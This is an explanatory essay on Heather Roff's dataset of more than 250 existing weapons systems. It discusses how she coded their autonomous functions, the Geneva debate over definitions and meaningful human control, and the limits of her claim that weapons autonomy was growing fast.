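# Heather Roff's dataset on autonomy in existing weapons systems

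## Why was a dataset of existing weapons needed?

The *Survey of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* is a dataset of more than 250 weapons that the political theorist Heather Roff compiled in 2015 and 2016. Most of the weapons were already in service, and they came from large manufacturers in five leading arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. Roff recorded what each one can do without a person, such as navigate, identify a target or fire. She published the results online as a free download on 30 September 2016. By then diplomats in Geneva had met three times to discuss autonomous weapons, which are roughly weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The diplomats had not agreed on a definition, and some of them said that no such weapons existed.

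### A small grant with two halves

Roff came to the subject from ethics rather than engineering. She received her doctorate in political science in 2010, and her first book, published in 2013, was about Kant and the international responsibility to protect populations. According to her curriculum vitae, from 2015 to 2017 she was a research scientist at Arizona State University's Global Security Initiative and a senior research fellow at Oxford. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, identifies her as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The committee is one of the founding groups of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Readers should know that she had a side in this debate, though it is no reason to distrust a table of capabilities.

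The money for Roff's project came from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. In the first half of 2015 the Institute called for proposals on keeping artificial intelligence safe and useful, and on 1 July it announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, gives the total as about $7 million, from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body. Open Philanthropy says it contributed $1,186,000. The Institute recommended $136,918 for Roff, about two per cent of the total, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*.

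The grant formally went to Arizona State, in partnership with Article 36, a London disarmament group whose managing director was Richard Moyes. Roff and Moyes divide the work into data, concepts and influence on policy in their slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, which share the project's title. For the data, Roff promised a free dataset on "existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons". For the concepts, she and Moyes set out to give some content to "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 had coined and governments had adopted without saying what it required.

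Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have real control over the use of force. It rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. It is hard to say in the abstract how much control the standard requires. Knowing how much control soldiers have over the weapons they use now makes the question easier, which was the practical reason for combining a dataset with political theory.

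### What the diplomats were arguing about

The forum in Geneva was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They held informal meetings of experts in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, where invited specialists gave talks and governments responded. Ninety countries attended in 2015. Roff spoke in a session on the military reasons for wanting autonomous weapons and the drawbacks of having them.

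In Wareham's account of that meeting, the delegates disagreed on the factual question of whether lethal autonomous weapons already existed. The British said that such weapons "do not exist and may never exist". Belarus and Cuba also said that there were none, and China spoke of a future system whose form nobody yet knew. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the meeting that armed forces already had weapons that could select targets without human intervention.

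These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on different ideas of what an autonomous weapon must do. The British delegation listed ten questions that targeting staff work through before an attack, and argued that no present or foreseeable machine could answer them. If an autonomous weapon has to do the work of a targeting staff, no existing weapon is close to qualifying. But weapons that pick out a radar or an incoming rocket by its signal and attack it have existed for decades, and they qualify if that is all autonomy requires. The British partly conceded this when they acknowledged that a limited number of defensive systems can run in automatic mode, with a person always setting the parameters.

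Meaningful human control fared somewhat better. Of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate, 18 showed interest in it. But France called the notion too vague, India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year, and the United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". China warned the others not to assume that states that had not spoken agreed. Much of the phrase's appeal was probably that it was open to interpretation.

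The debate over autonomous weapons drew on very few examples. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff complained that speakers repeatedly cited the same two or three systems, which "made it seem like there wasn't anything else to worry about". Kumar's profile of Roff names two of these systems, Israel's Harpy and the American Counter Rocket and Mortar system. The Harpy is a drone that has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, while the American system defends a site against incoming fire. Both are specialised, so a delegate who knew only these two could reasonably have thought autonomy was rare in modern arsenals, and would have had no way to tell whether an ordinary guided missile belonged in the discussion.

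### What the Red Cross asked for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, also wanted states to discuss real weapons rather than speculate. Its opening statement to the April 2015 meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), argued that if states discussed only hypothetical machines of the far future, they would neglect the autonomy in weapons that they already had or would soon deploy.

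To keep the talks focused, the ICRC proposed looking at a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Selecting here includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes intercepting, damaging and destroying it. Navigation is not a critical function, so a drone does not count as an autonomous weapon just because it can fly itself to a set point. The ICRC chose these functions because the law of war applies to them most directly. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm to civilians proportionate, and take precautions before an attack.

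Roff names this appeal as the main impetus for her dataset. She recalls the ICRC "basically" telling the meeting that "we need more data". The statement itself asked states to share their legal reviews of existing weapons with autonomy in the critical functions, and their experience of using them, specifically what limits they impose and how much human control they require. A scholar working from public sources could not supply legal reviews or rules of use, which governments hold, but she could list which weapons exist and what each can do. This was less than the ICRC wanted, though it is hard to see how the larger discussion could go far without such a list.

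A year later, ICRC (2016) explained why existing weapons are worth studying. Some already select and attack targets without human intervention, and commanders seem able to control them, so we can study what makes that control possible. For defences against missiles and rockets, it appears to depend on tight limits. Each weapon has a single task and mostly targets objects and vehicles. Its operators restrict where and for how long it runs on its own, and they can shut it off. Other weapons in service lack one or more of these limits. A loitering munition, an expendable weapon that waits over an area until a target appears and then strikes it, may search a wide region for a long time. Some torpedoes lie still for long periods under water, where it is difficult to send them an order to stop, before they attack. Comparing weapons in this way requires many cases, which delegates who kept discussing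 the Harpy did not have.

### Does "select" mean "detect"?

Counting autonomous weapons requires knowing what qualifies as one, and the most widely cited definition leaves this unclear. In a 2012 directive, the US Defense Department defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a "human operator". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. According to Kumar, Roff objected to it by asking, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" No international definition exists.

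Whether a given weapon selects its own targets depends on what "select" means. Suppose a crew fires a missile into an area where it expects enemy ships, and the missile uses its own sensors to find one and hit it. On one reading, the crew selected the target when it chose the area and the kind of object to strike, and the missile only detected something that fitted. On another, the missile selected the target, because nobody on the crew picked out that particular ship. The Department of Defense added to the ambiguity when it wrote that the directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, "including guided munitions that can independently select and discriminate targets".

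Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the directive's special certification requirement does not apply to this category. Officials can therefore develop and buy a weapon without that certification if they interpret "select" loosely enough to credit the selection to the operator. The category's boundary is still unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

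The ICRC avoids the puzzle by counting detection as part of selection, so its broad definition includes some weapons now in use. Others prefer a narrower definition that separates autonomous weapons, which act independently, from automated ones, which follow a program. But every weapon of this kind follows a program. The ICRC noted in 2016 that many experts see no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous", and the core legal and ethical questions are the same whichever word one uses.

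Roff thinks autonomy grows out of automation and is not a yes-or-no property. Many weapons in service are decades old, and armed forces have upgraded them one component at a time. She wanted to be able to ask, "what did we start with in 1967, and what do we have now?" A single label would not show these changes, so she recorded about twenty characteristics of each weapon separately and combined the relevant ones into scores for movement, targeting and more cognitive abilities such as planning.

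Roff was right, at least, not to wait for a definition. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it kept the old definition except for the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In 2026 the White House ordered another review, and Just Security found that the term still had no settled meaning. The CCW talks have not produced binding rules either. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the members agreed in November to continue for two more years.

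### Tasks rather than loops

Officials often try to reassure the public by promising to keep a human "in the loop". In the usual scheme, a person in the loop approves each attack, a person on the loop supervises and can step in, and a weapon with neither is out of the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as doing so.

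Roff went further, telling the Future of Life Institute that the phrase was "a really unhelpful heuristic". One of her two reasons was that people will always decide to use these systems. The British defence ministry speaks of the "empty hangar problem": nobody expects to open a hangar one morning and find that the aircraft has gone to war on its own. If a human decision to use the system counts, there is a human in every loop, and the phrase rules nothing out.

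Her other reason is that "loop" can refer to processes of very different lengths. It can mean the few moments from the decision to fire to the impact, or the whole targeting process of the United States or NATO, in which many people set goals, vet targets and choose weapons over a much longer period. A munition that searches for its own target has no human in the shorter loop but many in the longer one, so two delegates could disagree about whether it has a human in the loop and both be correct.

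Roff proposed to talk about the allocation of tasks instead. An autonomous system is one that can carry out some task by itself, so the questions are what the task is, how wide its scope is, and how much information and control the commander has before handing it over. Time and distance matter a great deal. The longer a weapon is deployed before it uses force, the more the situation can change, and the easier it is for everyone involved to say afterwards that they did not intend the result. Someone could accept a system that shoots down rockets over a base for ten minutes but refuse one that searches a province for vehicles all day.

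Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued for a different way to resolve the confusion in the same interview. He would leave the definition of autonomy alone and require armed forces to show that people meaningfully control the targeting and firing in each individual attack. The simplicity of this rule is an advantage for a treaty, but anyone who wanted to know which existing weapons would pass the test would still have to examine them function by function.

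A harder problem for an inventory is that a weapon may be used with less autonomy than it is capable of. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator must approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. This procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous, which a list of its functions would not show. In 2016, the ICRC similarly recommended studying the role of people in targeting rather than taking a purely technical focus on a weapon's "level of autonomy".

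Roff and Moyes listed the requirements for meaningful control in a briefing paper for the 2016 meeting, as part of the conceptual half of their project. These included predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and the chance for a person to intervene in time. The list rests on the claim that a commander is responsible for taking precautions and weighing proportionality in each attack. In Roff's words, "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent."

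## How were weapons chosen, coded and scored?

Roff started with the five countries that export the most weapons, rather than with a list of weapons already called autonomous. She took the ranking from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks arms sales. She then used SIPRI's list of the hundred largest arms companies to find the main manufacturers in each country, and looked up what they make. Roff and Moyes put the United States' share of the world's arms trade at 31%, Russia's at 27%, and China's, Germany's and France's at 5% each, for a total of 73%. Roff gave the total as 74% when she presented early results at an ICRC meeting in March 2016.

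This rule was an improvement on the handful of examples that delegates kept citing in Geneva. It determined where Roff would look before anyone knew what was there, so she could not simply pick weapons that suited an argument. Its weakness is its reliance on exports, since a country can sell relatively little and still be ahead in autonomy.

### What went into the dataset

Roff told the Future of Life Institute that, to be included, a weapon had to come from one of the leading manufacturers and be in service with one of the five countries. She added some weapons still in development, marked as such, to show where designs were heading. She used only public information.

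The project's scope seems to have widened over time. In March 2016, Roff spoke of surveying missile and bomb arsenals. By September, the examples included warships whose Aegis system can automatically fire defensive missiles at incoming threats, according to *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?*, a Defense One story about Roff's report on the data that The Fiscal Times reprinted.

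The number of weapons also rose and fell. Roff reported "over 230" in March. The figure was 284 in September, in both the Defense One story and Kumar's profile of Roff. The story was out by 27 September, when Rosenzweig (2016) quoted it in *AI on the Battlefield*. Roff said "about 250" in an interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 30 November, and the project's slides, which list activities up to December, have 256. The total is 284 again in Roff's *The Ontology of Autonomy for Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an Oxford lecture that went online in April 2017. None of these sources explains the differences. The gap between 256 and 284 is about a tenth of the dataset, so anyone who quotes a percentage from it should say which total they used.

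It is also unclear whether the dataset includes weapons with no automated functions. The Fiscal Times describes the 284 as systems with some degree of artificial intelligence, but Roff's stated rule covers everything that the leading manufacturers make and the five countries use. If Roff left out plain unguided bombs, the share of weapons that can follow a target will be higher in her dataset than in a real arsenal.

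### Fifteen variables

Some of the facts Roff recorded about each weapon are descriptive, such as who makes it, whether it operates in the air or at sea, and when it first entered service. The rest concern what the weapon can do, and Roff and Moyes list fifteen of these as "key variables".

They list only the names and the possible codes. The Fiscal Times quotes Roff's definition of homing and her account of image discrimination, but most of the explanations in this table are based on the ordinary meanings of the names, with some help from remarks she made elsewhere.

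| Variable | Code | What the weapon can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0/1 | Move under its own power |
| Homing | 0/1 | Direct itself to follow an identified target, whoever or whatever identified it |
| Navigation | 0/1 | Find its way to a position, for example by GPS |
| Persistence | 0/1 | Stay in an area and wait |
| Target identification, defensive | 0/1 | Recognise an incoming threat |
| Target identification, offensive | 0/1 | Recognise something to attack |
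| Target image discrimination | 0/1 | Tell targets from other things by comparing sensor data with stored images |
| Target ranking | 0/1 | Put several possible targets in order of priority |
| Acquire | 0/1 | Pick up a target within its sensor's field of view |
| Fire control | 0–4 | Aim and release its munitions, to some degree |
| Engagement decision | 0/1 | Decide to attack |
| Automatic communication sharing | 0/1 | Exchange information with other systems unprompted |
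| Goal setting and planning | 0/1 | Set itself objectives and work out how to reach them |
| Goal self-modification | 0/1 | Change its objectives once deployed |
| Learning and adaptation | 0/1 | Change its behaviour in response to experience |

Fourteen of the fifteen items are yes-or-no questions. Roff told the ICRC meeting that she had coded nearly everything this way to avoid the question of whether a weapon was "autonomous" or merely "automatic". People who disagree about those words can still agree on whether a missile can rank the ships in front of it. She gave two examples of weapons that scored a 1. The first was a weapon that can find a target by itself, identify it using automatic target recognition (software that matches what a sensor detects against a stored library of targets) and fire. The second was a close-in defensive weapon that senses an incoming threat, gives it a priority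 and shoots at it without an operator.

Roff insists that autonomy is a matter of degree. Her scheme codes each function yes or no, and the degree comes from how many functions a weapon has. In her Oxford lecture, she compared autonomy to a pile of sand. No single grain turns the sand into a pile, but enough grains do. In the same way, each function of a weapon might be ordinary automation on its own, while all of them together amount to more than automation.

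Roff used separate variables rather than a single scale of autonomy. Engineers often refer to Thomas Sheridan's scale from the late 1970s, which has ten levels running from a human doing everything to a machine doing everything. Roff thought the levels in between were arbitrary, and that most of them describe how a person and a machine interact rather than what either does alone. Separate variables also avoid forcing every weapon into one order, which is a problem when a missile may navigate very well but be unable to tell a tank from a bus.

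### Three scores

Roff combined the variables into three indices, each with a maximum of 1.0. The self-mobility index measures how well a weapon moves and finds its way, and consists of mobility, persistence, navigation and homing. The self-direction index concerns finding and acquiring targets, and consists of target identification, image discrimination, ranking, acquisition and an item called "Weapon Multi". The self-determination index covers the engagement decision, communication sharing, goal setting and planning, goal self-modification, and learning.

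Roff and Moyes describe each index as a "weighted, normalized sum". In its usual form, that means giving each function a weight for its importance, adding up the weights of the functions the weapon has, and dividing by the total of all the weights:

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each x is the code for one function, 0 or 1, and each w is that function's weight. Scores range from 0, for a weapon with none of the functions in the index, to 1.0, for a weapon with all of them. Roff may have normalised differently, for instance by dividing by the highest score in the dataset. In that case a score of 1.0 would mean only that no other weapon in the dataset scored higher.

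The formula is simple, but Roff and Moyes do not give the weights. They also do not define the component "Weapon Multi", which is not among their fifteen variables. It could refer, for example, to a weapon that carries several munitions or to one that attacks several targets. Fire control is one of the fifteen, and the only one with more than two codes, but it is in none of the three lists of components. Roff discussed it as part of self-direction in her lecture. It is also unclear whether offensive and defensive target identification count as one component or two.

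According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), Arizona State's website hosted the database and an accompanying analysis under the title "Autonomy, Robotics & Collective Systems". Searches found neither that page nor a codebook, so the real weights and the meaning of "Weapon Multi" remain unknown.

### Two invented weapons

We can still use two imaginary weapons to illustrate how scores of this kind behave, giving every function equal weight, which Roff may not have done.

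The first is an air-launched guided missile. It flies to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation, then picks up the laser spot a soldier is shining on the target and follows it to impact. The missile gets a 1 for mobility, navigation, homing and acquisition, and a 0 for everything else.

The second is a loitering munition. It flies to an area and circles there, comparing the radar signals it receives with a stored library. When a signal matches, the munition dives at the source without human approval. It gets a 1 for all four mobility functions and also for target identification, image discrimination, acquisition and the engagement decision. It gets a 0 for ranking because it attacks the first match it finds.

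These are the illustrative scores, with target identification counted once and "Weapon Multi" left out:

| Index | Guided missile | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 |
| Self-direction | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Self-determination | 0 ÷ 5 = 0.00 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 |

The order is sensible because both weapons move well by themselves, but only the missile depends on a person to show it the target. The exact scores are much less reliable. If "Weapon Multi" counts as a fifth function, the missile's self-direction becomes 0.2 or 0.4 and the munition's becomes 0.6 or 0.8, depending on whether each has it. The weights can make a larger difference. If the engagement decision counted four times as much as each of the other functions in its index, the munition's self-determination would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Roff and Moyes reasonably say that the scores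 are meant to show trends and relative differences, but even relative differences can depend on the weights.

Adding functions together can also hide the most important one. Imagine a second version of the munition that needs an operator's approval before it attacks but automatically shares what it detects with nearby munitions. It loses the point for the engagement decision and gains one for communication sharing. With equal weights, all three of its scores match the first version's, even though only the second version requires a person to approve each attack. Anyone using the dataset to study human control therefore has to look at the individual codes.

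The weighted sum is also in tension with the pile of sand. If autonomy emerges when certain functions come together, the combination should count for more than its parts, but in a weighted sum the ability to decide on an attack adds the same amount whether or not the weapon can also search for targets. In the lecture, Roff pictured weapons as points in a space with three axes, one for each index, and suggested that autonomy might begin to emerge somewhere in the region where all three are high. She did not say where that region starts.

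### What a yes or no leaves out

In her lecture, Roff explained self-mobility and self-direction by asking how well a weapon does something. Yes-or-no codes can record only whether the weapon does it, so a missile that sometimes finds the wrong ship gets the same 1 for homing as one that always finds the right ship. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Asaro recalled such an error in an American test in the 1980s, when a Harpoon missile tracked onto a merchant vessel and killed people aboard.

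The codes also don't record how widely a weapon can use a function. A munition that waits for ten minutes and one that waits for many hours are equally "persistent", though Roff considers time and distance central to whether a commander is in control. She told the ICRC meeting that some weapons could update their plans after launch, but that this mostly concerned navigation and not the attack. If a new route is enough to score a 1 on planning, a missile that flies around a storm scores the same as one that changes its target.

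The codes are coarse partly because the dataset covers more than 250 weapons. Finer codes would have needed information that manufacturers and armed forces seldom publish, so Roff would have had to guess more often, and the data would have been less useful.

Even the coarse codes depend on what is public. A 0 may mean that a weapon cannot do something or only that nobody has said it can, and Roff and Moyes list no separate code for "unknown". Codes can also be too high, since companies have an interest in making their products sound advanced. The gaps in public information probably differ by country. If Russian and Chinese sources disclose less than American ones, Russian and Chinese weapons will look less autonomous than they are.

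It was hard to determine how some weapons work. Roff told the ICRC meeting that certain anti-ship missiles can choose among several ships they have identified. But she could say only that they "appear" to do so by ranking the ships, "ostensibly" by preset criteria, which a lawyer would want to know more than anything else.

It is unclear whether anyone checked the coding. Researchers who build datasets like this often have a second person code some of the cases independently, then report how often the two agreed. Roff speaks of the coding as her own work, and neither she nor Moyes mentions a second coder in the interview, the lecture or the slides. This hardly matters for many variables, because two people are unlikely to disagree about whether a missile has GPS, but it matters more for the engagement decision. In March 2016 Roff gave a 1 to defensive weapons that fire at incoming threats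 without an operator. But in her lecture she argued that a purely defensive weapon only detects and responds, and that someone else made the selection earlier. A coder who accepted that argument might not code the weapon as deciding anything.

The dataset also scores each weapon separately, although Roff doubted that autonomy would first appear in a single weapon. She thought armed forces were more likely to combine older systems. For example, a commander might choose only an area and a general aim, and several unmanned aircraft would then share information and release loitering munitions over that large area. No single aircraft or munition would be an autonomous weapon, but together they could find and attack targets that no person had picked. The separate scores would not show this combined ability, except for occasional points for communication sharing.

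### Israeli and British weapons

Israel is not among the five exporters, so the selection rule leaves out its weapons, including the Harpy and Iron Dome, a rocket-defence system that another speaker described at the same ICRC meeting. Omitting well-known weapons did little harm to a project meant to widen the discussion, but it is a serious gap in a survey of the state of the art. Roff was aware of Israel's importance. The Fiscal Times quotes her warning that regional powers with greater abilities in this field, "such as Israel", might destabilise a region by using or exporting autonomous weapons. South Korea is missing too. The South Korean company DODAAM makes the Super aEgis II, the example of a robotic sentry weapon in SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017).

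Britain is also outside the five, but the dataset seems to include at least one weapon in British service. Article 36 published a photograph of a Typhoon aircraft carrying Brimstone missiles, and the caption called them "one of the systems looked at for this study". Roff may have made an exception. Weapons that several countries build together are also hard to sort by country, and Brimstone may have qualified through its manufacturer, MBDA, a European group with French and German branches as well as a British one.

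## Did the data show that weapons autonomy was growing quickly?

Roff thought so, and in September 2016 she wrote an article for the magazine Foreign Policy titled *Weapons Autonomy Is Rocketing*. Her findings support the more modest claim that weapons had gained many automated functions over about fifty years and that designers wanted to add more. They don't measure how fast autonomy grew. Most of the growth was in movement and targeting, with very little in planning or setting goals.

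### From guided missiles to target libraries

The history comes from Roff's *Sensor-fused munitions, missiles and loitering munitions*, the summary of her talk to the ICRC meeting in March 2016. From the 1960s, armed forces moved from unguided bombs to missiles that propel and steer themselves, so the main advances were in mobility, navigation and homing. More work on target identification, image discrimination and target ranking followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Roff tentatively attributed this to better sensors, image-processing software and faster microprocessors. Strategy also played a part, because armed forces wanted to fire from far away, and a missile that travels far has to find and recognise its target when it arrives.

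By 2016, Roff saw armed forces turning to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. They wanted automatic target recognition that could learn new targets when an enemy changed tactics. They were also interested in swarms, groups of vehicles that coordinate and could attack with or without a direct communication link.

The order is plausible, but the 1960s is too late a starting date. Homing torpedoes have existed since the Second World War, as Just Security points out, and in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, Roff herself dated the first autonomous weapon to 1944, when the Allies were defending against German V-1 flying bombs. Radar tracked the bomb, a computer calculated where to aim, and a gun fired a 90-millimetre shell with a fuse that set it off once it came close enough. People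 switched on the radar and the computer and loaded the shell, and the rest was automatic.

Other people start the count at different points. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. But the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argued for a ban partly because "only precursor systems and technology demonstrators" existed at the time. The same weapons could therefore be described as growth since 1944 or as precursors to growth that has yet to begin.

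### What weapons could do in 2016

Homing was the most common function in the dataset. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that most "smart" weapons had high self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, had self-determination. Weapons could get themselves to a place or a target, and the more advanced ones could recognise the target on arrival, but they could not set their own goals or missions.

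The self-determination index also covers the decision to engage, which some defensive weapons make without an operator, and communication sharing, which Roff listed among the areas where weapons had advanced most. A weapon with either ability should score above zero, so "few, if any" presumably means that few weapons scored high, or that Conn had only goals and planning in mind. It can't mean that almost no weapon could fire without a person's approval.

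The general picture matches what other specialists thought at the time. Horowitz (2016) wrote that armed forces already used autonomy extensively in autopilots, target tracking, guidance and detonation, but he regarded the speed of further progress as an open question.

### Weapons that wait for a match

Some weapons set off without a specific target, loiter over an area and compare what they detect with a stored library of possible targets. Roff called this "a new frontier of autonomy" in her report on the data, which The Fiscal Times quotes at length. Few deployed systems could do this, but the technology was "a heavy component of systems in development".

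With simple homing, a person can pick out a particular tank for the weapon to follow, whereas with a library, the person chooses a kind of object and an area, and the weapon selects which individual object to hit. It doesn't need to plan or set goals to do this. A weapon can therefore take over an important part of the targeting decision while its self-determination score stays low, because Roff's indices count persistence under self-mobility and target identification under self-direction.

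The technology at this frontier was also older than it looked. The Israeli Harpy had worked this way for more than twenty years, but the dataset did not cover Israeli weapons, so the Harpy was not counted in the "low number" of deployed systems. Roff found that such systems were uncommon in the arsenals she surveyed, but this did not show that they were new.

According to the passage of the Foreign Policy article that Conn quotes, the emerging trend had more to do with communications and target identification, including telling friend from foe, than with hardware. Roff also saw a push for learning and for systems that could change their plans while deployed. In short, armed forces would give weapons "more things and vaguer tasks".

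One way to gauge a weapon's autonomy is by how vague an order it can carry out. A weapon told to "stop armoured vehicles using this road" has much more to work out than one told to "destroy that tank". Conn concluded that newer systems would need more self-determination. That may be right, but existing weapons mostly lacked this ability, so there was hardly any past growth on which to base the forecast.

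### Can a list of current weapons show a trend?

The following criticisms are based on how Roff built the dataset, not on a published critique. Measuring growth requires knowing what weapons could do at several dates. Roff collected weapons that were in service in 2015 and 2016, along with the year each first entered service, so a weapon from 1970 appears only if somebody was still using it 45 years later. The weapons that lasted were probably the better designs, so they may make the 1970s look more advanced than they were. The bias can also run the other way. If a navy tried a missile that searched for its own targets and then withdrew it, the dataset leaves it out, and similar missiles built later seem more novel than they are.

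Upgrades also make it hard to date a system's functions. A missile might enter service in 1967 with simple homing, then gain satellite navigation in 1995 and a target library in 2010. If the dataset lists it once, with its original date and current functions, a chart of functions by year will show a target library in 1967. Giving each version its own row would fix the dates but count one design three times. It isn't clear which method Roff used.

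Giving new functions an old date hides growth, so this is no reason to think that Roff exaggerated. The weapons in development are more likely to have inflated the trend. Companies publicise what is new about a project, and routine replacements get little attention, so a list from public sources will lean towards ambitious designs. Some of those will lose features or never enter service. Small numbers would make this worse. If 20 weapons were in development and eight could loiter and match targets, the share would be 40%. If governments then cancelled four of the eight, it would fall to 25%. We can't tell from Roff's phrases "low number" and "heavy component" whether the real figures were so fragile.

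A count of weapon types is also a poor guide to what happens in war. The dataset counts each type once, whether an army owns fifty or fifty thousand and whether or not it has ever fired one. Ten new kinds of stealth drone that nobody buys would therefore look like faster growth than one cheap munition that changes how armies fight.

A claim that autonomy was "rocketing" needs evidence of a high or rising rate, such as the number of functions that a typical new weapon gained per decade. Roff's accounts give an order of events instead. Getting from guided missiles to the first attempts at target recognition that learns took about half a century, which is not obviously fast. Her accounts show the direction of change much more clearly than its speed, since the newer designs left more tasks to the weapon than the older ones did.

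Roff's emphasis had changed by 2024, when she worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research organisation. She told the Carnegie Council that armed forces had relied on this technology for more than 70 years without anyone making a fuss. Her interviewer quoted one of her recent articles, which argued that the history of today's weapons "shows that we are not in some new paradigm". She did not necessarily contradict herself, because weapons can gain functions for decades without a break from the past, but the 2016 title would probably not suit the later article.

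### Replacing people or working with them?

In 2016 the Pentagon said publicly that artificial intelligence would help people fight. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work promoted what officials called "centaur warfighting". *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) lists human-machine combat teaming among the five building blocks of Work's plan. Roff disagreed. She wrote in her report that armed forces were not developing autonomy to fight "alongside humans on the battlefield, but to displace them", and that the trend was stronger among drones in development.

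The dataset is badly suited to showing whether weapons autonomy was growing quickly. Its fifteen key variables record what a weapon can do by itself, but none records how it works with a person, so every capability coded as 1 looks like a task that a machine has taken from someone. If every pilot in an air force relied on software for advice all day, the dataset would not show it, because the software is not a weapon. Homing takes over a missile's steering, but it displaces no crew, because guided missiles never had one, and a person still launches the missile.

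Roff had a better argument about stealth drones, such as the experimental nEUROn, Taranis and X-47B. They were meant to enter defended airspace, where they would probably lose contact with their operators, and destroy the defences. They would have to share information with other aircraft when they could, and attack and replan when necessary. Their operators could do little as teammates while out of contact. But the argument depends on this mission, and it doesn't apply to weapons whose operators stay in contact.

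Later evidence on military AI as a whole favours the Pentagon's description. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) finds that AI "does not replace humans", although personnel deal with it more often. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found that American systems were mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the speed and scale of US air strikes in Iran. Neither source is a survey of weapons, so Roff could still be right about them. Even when software helps people rather than replacing them, they may have less time to judge each strike if it lets the same staff approve many more.

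The US Air Force now wants to combine the two ideas. Its goal is more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, according to The Cipher Brief's *The global race to produce AI driven war machines*, and it plans for such aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. That would be the closest yet to a centaur in the air, but a purchasing goal is evidence of intentions, as are the developmental weapons in Roff's dataset.

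### Where would autonomous weapons come from?

Roff told the ICRC that autonomous weapons might develop in three ways. A manufacturer might deliberately build one as a single missile, torpedo, mine or swarm, most likely for use in the air or at sea, where there are fewer obstacles to avoid. Armed forces might combine older systems, which she thought was most likely to happen first. Or manufacturers might make sensors, munitions and vehicles as modules that fit together in different ways. No single module would be an autonomous weapon, but the manufacturers could foresee that some combinations would be.

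Only the first of these gives a government one obvious thing to inspect. A lawyer who reviewed each module separately could approve all of them without considering the weapon they form together. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, addresses a similar problem. It argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and for changing the definition of autonomous weapons to match. This seems to support Roff's expectation about combined systems.

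Roff warned that regional powers such as Israel might use autonomy in destabilising ways, but she based this on her general knowledge, not on the dataset. According to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), Israel has reportedly used autonomous drones and AI software from Elbit Systems in Gaza, where they have killed Palestinian civilians. It is much harder to tell how much the autonomy itself has destabilised the region.

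### The forecasts in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine has been the largest test of Roff's forecasts. She was right about target recognition. Boyd, Trabucco and Conn (2025) write in *Strategika* that both armies use AI to locate and identify targets and to pilot drones. The historian Phillips O'Brien, in *AI is starting to Rule the Battlefield*, describes an "enormous acceleration" in the use of AI to control weapons.

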